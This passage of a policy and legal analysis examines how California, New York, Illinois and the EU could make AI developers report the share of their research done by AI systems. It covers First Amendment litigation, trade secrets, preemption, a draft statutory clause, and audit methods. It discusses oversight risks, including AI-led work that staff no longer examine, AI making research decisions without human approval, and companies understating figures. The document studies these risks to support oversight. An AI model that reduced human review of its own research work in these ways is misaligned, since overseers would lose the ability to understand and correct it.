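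SB 53's existing duties may be more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge than a duty to report how much research is done by AI. Assessing catastrophic risk involves predictions about uncertain events, as the climate-risk reports did, although SB 53, unlike the climate law, lets developers choose their own method. If a court struck down the duty to summarise those assessments, developers would no longer have to report a figure required only in the summary.

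### Reports to an agency

The law is less settled when a company reports to a government agency rather than the public. The Ninth Circuit discussed this problem at length in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Oregon drug-pricing case. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, argued that every compulsory report is compelled speech and gets strict scrutiny unless it qualifies as commercial speech. Oregon argued that strict scrutiny applies only when a report forces a company to make a political or ideological statement.

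The Ninth Circuit found Oregon's approach more persuasive. It cited an Eighth Circuit ruling on a tax form for cash transactions and a D.C. Circuit ruling on investment managers' quarterly reports of their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Neither court treated these reports as compelled speech, and the D.C. Circuit applied a test close to the lenient one used for ordinary regulation. A quarterly count of research tasks looks much like a quarterly report of holdings. But the Ninth Circuit didn't adopt Oregon's approach, because the pricing law survived under either approach.

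Confidential reports are still subject to the First Amendment. California's children's safety law involved confidential reports, and the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny in 2024 because companies had to give opinions about harmful content. Under PhRMA's approach, a published figure on research automation might get intermediate scrutiny while the same figure in a confidential summary got strict scrutiny, even though publication is more intrusive. This is because the argument for treating the figure as commercial speech is that buyers or investors can use it, and they can't use a number that only state officials see. The judges in the Oregon case noted a similar oddity, since a disclosure in a television advertisement could be easier to defend than one in an annual report to the state.

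The state could also collect the figure and publish it itself. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what percentage of donations they passed on to charity. The Court added that, as a general rule, the state could publish the financial forms that fundraisers had to file. A state website listing each developer's figure would follow that suggestion, as long as the figure wasn't a trade secret.

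PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to hear the Oregon case. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* lists the first question as whether correcting "information asymmetries" about a product is enough to justify a reporting requirement under intermediate scrutiny. California and New York would justify requiring a figure on research automation mainly on safety grounds, so their requirements might survive a ruling that correcting information asymmetries isn't enough. A ruling that reporting requirements get strict scrutiny would be far worse for them. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reported on 22 June that the justices had asked the federal government for its opinion. The government depends on compulsory reports for taxes, securities, chemicals and medical devices, so it has good reason to resist the strictest version of PhRMA's argument.

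### xAI's suit over training data

The first major test of an AI disclosure law is a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, filed in December 2025 to challenge California's Assembly Bill 2013. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data that covers twelve topics. One topic is whether the developer uses synthetic data, often material that one AI model generates to train another. California therefore already requires a yes-or-no answer about one small part of AI's role in building AI.

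Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. He was inclined to call them factual and uncontroversial, but applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", since the evidence might show that the summaries did little to help consumers or that the state had asked for too much.

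xAI also argued that the law was too vague, saying it didn't know what "dataset" meant. The judge noted that the company used the word easily throughout its own complaint. A statute that required developers to report the "AI share of research work" without defining it would give them a stronger vagueness argument than xAI had, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure that share differently.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of the company and mentioned the drug-pricing and climate rulings. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

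A broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could pause such laws unpredictably even if the companies eventually lost. Not all free-speech advocates support xAI. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in its own brief that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products, according to its *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*.

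### What rivals could learn

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A single company-wide percentage probably has little such value. A rival that learned that AI systems led 50 per cent of the invented developer's research tasks would learn that heavy automation was possible, which Anthropic and OpenAI have already said publicly.

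Rivals could learn more from a breakdown by type of work. If the company had to report that agents led 90 per cent of its data preparation and 5 per cent of its work on model design, rivals would know where the tools were worth buying. Regular figures would also show when the share jumped, and a competitor could look for a new model or method from around that date. Percentages can reveal spending even without totals. If a rival had a good estimate that the invented developer spent $3.6 billion on computing power for research, and the developer reported that agents used 11 per cent of it, the rival could work out that the budget for agents was about $400 million.

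A law could therefore make public the share of research done by AI and keep the breakdown confidential, much as Anthropic let METR publish its headline estimate but not most of the evidence. Both state laws already combine confidential summaries with public documents that companies may redact.

The right to withhold trade secrets can defeat a publication rule, though. Oregon has a similar disclosure law for drug prices, and by May 2020 manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. By December 2023, PhRMA counted more than 10,500 claims. Oregon can publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it, but the Ninth Circuit noted that the state had never published any information that a company had claimed as a trade secret. SB 53 requires developers to justify their redactions, but they don't need the state's approval.

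A developer that advertises its AI share has a weaker claim to keep it secret. Anthropic can't call its 26 per cent figure for August confidential after putting it on its website. It could technically still claim secrecy for the next quarter's figure, because publishing one number doesn't release all later ones, and a company might value choosing when to publish. But it would struggle to explain how the new figure could harm it when the old one had been well received. The logs and classification methods behind the number could still be secret. A company that had never published anything would be in a stronger position, provided it could say exactly what the secret was. xAI failed to do this for its training data, describing its secrets too generally for the judge to separate them from common knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training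 data law*.

If a state forced a company to disclose a real trade secret, the company could argue that the state had taken its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026) reports PhRMA's argument that publication makes such secrets worthless. The Ninth Circuit rejected this challenge to Oregon's law as a whole, and PhRMA (2026) complains that, under the ruling, drugmakers cannot reasonably expect secrecy because their industry is so heavily regulated. That reasoning would help a state less against AI developers, who had no law like SB 53 to follow before 2026.

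In the leading Supreme Court case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the court recognised a possible claim over pesticide data that Monsanto gave the federal government while a statute guaranteed confidentiality, but not over data it submitted when it had notice that the data could be disclosed. California and New York now promise confidentiality for internal-use summaries. *Monsanto* suggests that a later law could require developers to publish figures from that point on with little risk, but that publishing the old summaries would be much harder to defend.

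### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The department's list had to include laws that might compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that violated the First Amendment. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. States with laws on the list risked losing some federal broadband money.

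The passage on the First Amendment covers only disclosure that would be unconstitutional anyway, so it doesn't reduce what a state may require. An executive order also can't override a state statute by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can do that. The FCC's power concerns communication by wire and radio. Developers sell their models over networks, but an FCC rule about their internal research would stretch that power a long way.

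The task force could instead argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, although Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state law doesn't reach beyond the state. The Supreme Court made the commerce argument harder in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from closely confined pigs even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. In the Oregon case, the trial judge also rejected PhRMA's claim that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act preempted the state's reporting law.

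Congress could preempt state AI laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Republican leaders dropped a plan to put similar language in that year's defence bill. The White House asked Congress again for preemption in March 2026, but both state laws remain on the books. In September 2026 the news outlet CNA reported that no federal law was aimed specifically at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and that they had no broad duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models.

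### SB 53 as the national standard

As a compromise, Congress could adopt SB 53's rules nationally and bar states from adding to them. Companies would write one set of documents instead of several, and they already have a year's experience with California's. Supporters of a light federal law could also point out that SB 53 has not stopped anyone from releasing a model.

ARI argues that the act would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework because it has no systematic check on whether companies keep their promises, no minimum standard for those promises and no emergency powers. It quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the act "does a little, not enough". ARI wrote this before New York amended the RAISE Act, and offered that law's duty to have reasonable safeguards as a better model. New York has since dropped much of what ARI admired, so ARI's case for a stronger national law now has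 less support from the states.

ARI's objection that federal law is slow to update matters most for reporting the share of research done by AI. California passes hundreds of bills a year and could add the figure to SB 53 in any session, while federal amendments can take years even when most people agree on them. If Congress copied SB 53 as it stands and made it a ceiling on state requirements, no developer in the United States would have to report the figure, and New York would lose its power to add reporting requirements. If the federal law were only a floor, states could still require more. ARI wants an agency to have the power to change what safety frameworks and incident reports must cover. If the agency could also change what internal-use summaries must cover, it could require the figure even under a ceiling.

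### What would survive preemption

If Congress displaced state laws on frontier AI, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would probably no longer apply. Promises in a company's framework would probably lose their value too, because the state could no longer fine the company for breaking them. General consumer protection laws might survive, depending on the wording of the federal law. If they did, a state could still sue a developer that advertised a false percentage of research done by AI, but it couldn't require a developer to report one.

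States could instead require this reporting through their own purchasing. The 2025 order excluded state procurement of AI from the preemption it wanted Congress to enact. California might therefore require any company that sells it an AI model to report how much of the research behind that model was done by AI. The condition would have to concern the product, since courts don't let states use contracts as disguised regulation. A developer could also avoid the condition by not selling to the state.

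The federal routes don't depend on state law. The FTC could still order special reports, congressional committees could subpoena records, and NIST could ask during a voluntary test if the Whitesides bill passed. Securities law is another possible route for companies with listed shares. According to CNA, they must already disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. No such rule covers research automation, but the SEC could propose one if it thought investors needed to know how much research AI does. That rule would face the same First Amendment questions as a state law.

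Federal preemption would not stop the EU's AI Office from requesting the figure from any American developer with a systemic-risk model on the European market. The US government could object, as it did to the Code, but an American statute can't cancel a duty under European law.

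## What a disclosure clause would have to specify

California's legislature, New York's new office and the signatories of the EU Code could each write a duty to report AI's share of research. Each would have to decide what to count, whose work to include, how often companies report, who sees and checks the figure, and what happens when it is wrong. Companies can reasonably object to almost any answer, but leaving one of these questions open would be worse.

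### The unit of work

Lines of code are the easiest unit to count, but the share written by AI is no longer very informative. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code. A share that high has little room to rise, even if AI takes on much more of the rest of the research.

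Research tasks are closer to what people want to know about, but a company can divide them as it likes. In its first quarter, the invented developer completed 4,000 tasks and AI led 1,000 of them, or 25 per cent. If its software logged those 1,000 as 2,000 smaller tasks, AI's share would be 2,000 of 5,000, or 40 per cent, with no change in the work. This could happen by accident, because agents often break a job into parts. A company that wanted a low figure could instead log the same work as 250 larger tasks, which would make AI's share 250 of 3,250, or just under 8 per cent.

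Weighting each task by the hours a skilled person would need without AI solves this problem. AI's 1,000 tasks would have taken a person four hours each, so they count as 4,000 of the developer's 52,000 hours however the software divides them. Somebody has to estimate those hours, which is why ARI prefers computing power as the measure. But OpenAI already sorts its agents' tasks by how long a person would take, so at least one large developer can produce such estimates, and an auditor can redo a sample of them.

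A clause would also have to define which work counts toward the total. When Chan and colleagues define AI researchers for a different metric, they leave out staff who build products on top of existing models, along with business, marketing and legal staff, and a clause could do the same. It is harder to decide how to treat work that no person would have done. Suppose agents at the invented developer ran experiments overnight that would have taken people 50,000 hours, and everybody ignored the results. AI's share would jump from 8 to 53 per cent (54,000 ÷ 102,000). Counting only tasks whose results the company kept or acted on would exclude those experiments. Companies might argue about what "acted on" means, but their records should show which results led to a later decision or ended up in a model.

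### Work done by AI

Anthropic's "leads" level allows people to correct the work. If staff corrected an agent once during 400 of the invented developer's 1,000 AI-led tasks, the share of tasks led by AI would be 25 per cent under a rule that counted corrected tasks and 15 per cent under one that didn't.

The stricter rule is easier to check, because agents' logs record every message a person sends. It would also produce lower figures than Anthropic publishes and ignore the large amount of work that people and AI share. Companies could fairly object that this understates their use of AI. Adding the shared work back would not help much, though, because the combined figure at Anthropic is already above 90 per cent and, like the figure for lines of code, has little room to rise.

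Under a strict rule, a company that feared regulation could reduce AI's share to zero by having its staff type "continue" once during every task. The definition should therefore count an instruction as human intervention only if it changes how the work is done. The rule errs in the opposite direction when a person writes a ten-page plan before the agent starts, because it credits the whole task to AI even though she did much of the thinking. That error seems tolerable as long as the company counts such tasks the same way every quarter.

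### Companies and models

SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue but puts the duties on the developer alone. A company could therefore keep its most automated research out of the reported figure by moving it to a sister company or a contractor. To prevent this, the clause should cover research done by or for the developer and its affiliates. It can limit the total to research on foundation models, which SB 53 already defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This would exclude affiliates' AI research on things like self-driving cars, which a conglomerate would object to counting.

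A disclosure clause should count work done by any AI system, regardless of who made it or whether it is for sale. Otherwise, the hypothetical developer could leave out the tasks led by a competitor's model and by its own unreleased model, which together make up three-quarters of its AI-led tasks in the second quarter.

The revenue threshold is a bigger gap. Bodkin and colleagues mention Recursive, a startup that openly pursues self-improving AI. A company with that aim could automate nearly all its research while earning far less than $500 million a year. ARI's test of $100 million in yearly training spending would catch more of these companies, and a legislature could apply it to this clause alone. But SB 53's findings say the state should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so some legislators would see even that as breaking a promise.

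### The reporting period and the method

The clause should require a report for each calendar quarter, because SB 53's schedule is flexible and a yearly report would not show most of an increase like Anthropic's. A developer's figures might swing with its release cycle, since the weeks before a launch involve more testing, but readers can allow for that by comparing several quarters. Rating a random sample of tasks instead of all of them would reduce the work.

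Because methods for measuring AI's share of research are still developing, the clause could let developers change theirs if they explained the change. They should also recalculate earlier quarters using the new method, so that readers can compare the figures over time. Suppose a developer reports that AI did 38 per cent of its research, then replaces the AI model that rates its tasks and reports 45 per cent for the next quarter. If the new model also gives 45 per cent for the earlier quarter, the rise came entirely from the change of model. Developers would need to keep their old records to make this recalculation.

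### Publication

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might publish only industry-wide totals. An average does little to hide each company's figure when few companies report. Suppose three companies report and the state publishes an average of 30 per cent. The three shares must add up to 90, so a company whose share is 26 per cent knows that the other two add up to 64. If the second company has announced 40 per cent in a blog post, the first can work out that the third company's share is 24 per cent. If the first company has also published its own share, anyone can work out the third company's.

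If ten companies reported what share of their research is done by AI and only the average, 30 per cent, were published, a company at 26 per cent could work out only that the other nine average 30.4 per cent. But the average would also hide a company far ahead of the rest, which is what officials most need to see. It would be 30 per cent if all ten companies were at 30, and also if nine were at 24 and one was at 84.

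Publishing each company's percentages and keeping the hours and the method confidential would be simpler. Rivals would learn little from a single company-wide percentage, and the companies that already publish one have shown that they can tolerate doing so. A company with a low share might reasonably worry that customers or recruits would think it was behind, but trade secret law doesn't protect against embarrassment.

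### Checking the figure

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks on developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of California's text but requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) both single out this requirement as the main difference from California and New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

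The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the results. The auditor sees all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer may ban copying, restrict note-taking and require the work to be done on its premises. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit's method. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

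As the law stands, these audits won't check AI's share of research, because they cover compliance with section 10 of the act, which doesn't require developers to report that share. Section 10 does include the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, so if Illinois added the figure to those summaries, the existing audits would cover it. The audits could also cover the figure without a new law. Section 10 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so if a company promised in its framework to report the figure, and used that framework in both California and Illinois, the Illinois auditor would have to check whether it kept the promise.

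An auditor could test the reported number by rating a random sample of tasks again. If a fraction *p* of the company's ratings are wrong and the auditor checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a tenth of the ratings are wrong, 22 checks give a 90 per cent chance. Finding one error proves little, though, since any large set of ratings contains some. To estimate a share of tasks to within about five percentage points, the auditor would need to rate about 400 (2 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 0.05). A share weighted by hours would need more, because a few long tasks count heavily. This would take several weeks for an auditor who has to work in the developer's office and may not copy anything.

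The main weakness is the auditor's independence, because the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Bodkin and colleagues point out that there are few leading AI companies and few organisations able to check them, so an auditor that angered one client could lose much of its business. They consider mandatory audits stronger if the company can't choose the auditor.

### Penalties for errors

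A developer should face a heavier penalty for not reporting than for getting a difficult estimate wrong. SB 53 doesn't clearly make that distinction. Lawmakers cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis, but an honest error could still draw a fine. The good-faith exemption covers only misleading statements, and the state could argue that a report with a wrong number is not a compliant document. A new clause would need its own protection for honest errors that a company corrects.

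Developers will also ask who can sue. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts, while California lets only its Attorney General seek fines but doesn't expressly bar private lawsuits. A company reporting an estimate every quarter would have good reason to want an express bar.

### A draft clause

The following text could be added to section 22757.12(d) of SB 53, after the existing sentence on summaries.

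> (2) Within 30 days after each calendar quarter, a large frontier developer shall report the following to the Office of Emergency Services, whether or not it assessed any risk in that quarter.
>
> (A) The research hours completed by or for the developer and its affiliates.
>
> (B) The part of (A) in tasks that AI systems completed without human intervention, including unreleased systems and systems made by others.
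>
> (C) The part of (B) whose results a person examined before the developer relied on them.
>
> (D) The kinds of research decisions that AI systems may make without a person's approval.
>
> (E) The method used to calculate the figures and, if it has changed, the figures for the previous four quarters recalculated under the new method.
>
> (3) "Research hours" means the time a skilled person without AI would need for tasks in developing, testing or securing foundation models, counting only tasks whose results the developer kept or acted on. "Human intervention" means an instruction, after the first, that changes how the work is done.
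>
> (4) The office shall publish, for each developer, (B) as a percentage of (A) and (C) as a percentage of (B). It shall keep the rest confidential.
>
> (5) No penalty applies to an honest error that the developer corrects within 45 days of finding it, or to any error in its first four reports unless the developer knew the report was false.

The words "whether or not it assessed any risk" are needed because the current text requires a summary only of assessments that exist. The office, not the company, would publish the percentages, because that is easier to defend under the First Amendment. The exemption for the first four reports covers errors but not a failure to report, so companies would have to start measuring immediately.

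New York's office could require its quarterly summaries to include items (A) to (E), after making the finding that section 1429 requires. Because of the act's territorial limit, the rule should also require companies to report where they use each model. The office probably couldn't promise that the Attorney General would not sue over an early mistake, but it could get much the same result by making the first four reports voluntary.

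In the EU Code, the clause would fit best in Measure 7.1, which covers a model's use in developing other models. But a Model Report covers only one model, so a company-wide figure would need a separate annex with its own schedule. The EU version would drop paragraph (4), because the Code leaves publication to the signatories, and paragraph (5), because the AI Act sets the fines.

### The clause applied to the invented developer

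In the first quarter, AI led 1,000 four-hour tasks and people led 3,000 tasks of 16 hours each. In the second quarter, AI led 2,000 of the 4,000 tasks. Suppose the 1,000 tasks AI added were all 16-hour tasks, nobody intervened in the tasks AI led, and staff checked most of the results at first but fell behind later.

| Item | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Research hours | 52,000 | 52,000 |
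| (B) Completed by AI without intervention | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| (C) Of those, examined by a person | 3,600 | 12,000 |
| Published: (B) as a percentage of (A) | 8% | 38% |
| Published: (C) as a percentage of (B) | 90% | 60% |

The share of tasks only doubled, from 25 to 50 per cent, while the share of hours rose almost fivefold because AI had moved on to longer tasks. Combining the two published percentages also shows that the amount of AI work nobody examined rose 20-fold, from 400 hours to 8,000.

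Splitting the 1,000 tasks in two would not change the table. The company could still lower its published share by estimating fewer hours for the work AI does. If it claimed that the 1,000 longer tasks AI took over would have needed only eight hours each, (B) would fall to 12,000 hours and (A) to 44,000, and the published share would be 27 per cent instead of 38. An auditor could catch this by comparing those tasks with similar ones that people did in the first quarter. That comparison gets harder each year, as fewer people do such work without AI.

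### A number without a limit

A regulator who received these percentages would not know what level should cause concern. Bodkin and colleagues centre their critique of research automation metrics, including those of Chan and colleagues, on this problem, asking "what value of metrics indicates excessive risk?" They add that Anthropic and OpenAI have published no threshold at which their measures would trigger limits, and that none of those measures shows whether staff understand the work. Experts may not be able to agree on a limit either. In a survey they cite of 25 AI researchers, 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but some doubted that anyone could draw a useful line. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger.

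Their alternative is the comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and questions the people responsible for it at short notice for about ninety minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. Between them, they must be able to explain the design, the code and the main decisions. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, which no one in the field can explain. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the staff can show that they understand it. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's right to release anything.

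To support their case, Bodkin and colleagues studied human review in open-source AI projects. They compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 across 2,135 GitHub repositories belonging to 224 organisations. By the end, at least 17 per cent of proposed code changes showed traces of AI, and the median regular contributor was submitting 183 per cent more code. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of merged changes with no detected AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, although the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by number of contributors. For accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30, or to about 40 per cent in projects active throughout.

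Review comments per thousand lines also fell, to 36 per cent of the early 2024 rate for changes with detected AI use and to 46 per cent for the rest. The study counted generated files as code, which lowers the number of comments per line, and it can't detect AI use that leaves no trace. Companies' private code may also get a different kind of review from open-source code. The result is still a warning for item (C) of the draft clause, because a report that recorded only whether somebody had reviewed the work would have shown almost no change for most of this code, even though reviewers were writing less than half as many comments per line.

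The critique is right that AI's share of research can't serve as a limit, but the figure could still be worth collecting. Comprehension audits cover only a small sample of a company's research, and nobody has tried them at a leading developer. The proposed pilot involves 22 audits over three months, taking about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the staff's. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to use measures such as the rate of human review to decide where to look. A regulator could use the reported share in the same way, responding to changes in it rather than to a particular level. If the invented developer's published figures moved from 8 and 90 per cent to 38 and 60, an official could ask why, or send in an auditor to find out whether the staff still understood the work.

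### Greenhouse-gas reporting as a precedent

Governments have previously required companies to measure and report a number without limiting it. In 2007, Congress told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require large emitters of greenhouse gases to report their emissions. The EPA's 2009 rule covered most facilities that emit the equivalent of at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but did not cap their emissions. About 8,000 facilities came to report under it, and the EPA publishes each facility's figures.

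Several features of the EPA's greenhouse gas reporting programme resemble those of the draft clause. The EPA set out calculation methods for each type of source, but for the first three months of 2010 it let facilities use the best monitoring methods they had. Companies certify their own reports and the EPA checks them for errors. California's separate programme requires large emitters to hire accredited outside verifiers, as Illinois will for AI. When the EPA raised the weight it gives to methane from 21 to 25 times that of carbon dioxide, facilities appeared to emit more although they had released no more gas, and the agency recalculated its published totals for earlier years.

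Emissions are easier to measure than AI's share of research, because a power plant can calculate its emissions from the fuel it burns, and voluntary accounting standards already existed when reporting became mandatory. Estimates of how long a task would have taken a person have no comparably solid basis. The EU's AI Act is a closer but narrower precedent, since it already requires developers to document how much computing power they used to train a general-purpose model. Reporting programmes can also end. In September 2025 the EPA proposed dropping the emissions reporting requirement for most facilities, which would end a data series of about 15 years.

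### Companies that stop measuring or understate

The draft clause requires companies to measure, so they couldn't avoid reporting by ceasing to measure. It can't ensure that they measure carefully or honestly. Outside data collection, as Chan and colleagues propose, would help, and so could reports from staff. In Illinois, when an employee reports a violation through a large developer's anonymous channel, the developer must give the employee monthly updates on what it is doing about it.

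A long series in one unit also makes it harder to sustain an understated share. If the invented developer reported 25 per cent when the true share was 38, it would have to hide a similar gap in every later quarter or explain a sudden jump when it stopped. Its figures would also have to be consistent with what it told investors and customers about its agents' productivity. The penalty-free first year matters because a company that reports honestly from the start has no earlier understatement to conceal. It would also give officials time to find out which definitions don't work before anyone can be fined over them.

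Even so, some companies would probably understate how much of their research AI does. If a company's figure is too low by the same margin each quarter, officials could still see whether the share is rising or falling, which they can't do now.

### The last human task

The reported share may also change little just when research speeds up most. Suppose AI does 49,400 of the invented developer's 52,000 research hours, or 95 per cent, and works 20 times as fast as a person. AI's part takes 2,470 hours (49,400 ÷ 20), and the people's part, mostly choosing what to try next, takes 2,600. If each step has to wait for the one before, the whole programme takes 5,070 hours. If AI then takes over the people's part at the same speed, the programme takes 2,600 hours (52,000 ÷ 20). The research goes almost twice as fast, but the reported share rises only from 95 to 100 per cent.

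The figure would already have given some warning by then, since a company can't reach 95 per cent without passing 50 and 80. But officials who relied on it alone could miss the final step. Item (D) is in the draft clause because the list of decisions would change on the day the company let AI choose the next training run without asking anyone, even if the hours barely changed. The survey of high-stakes decisions would help show whether people's approvals meant anything, and an outside estimate like METR's would show whether progress had sped up.

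This information would be due 30 days after the end of each quarter, so it could still arrive up to four months after the event. A legislature more worried about the last step than the trend could add ARI's rule that developers report a material change within four business days, and specify that a new entry on the list counts as a material change.
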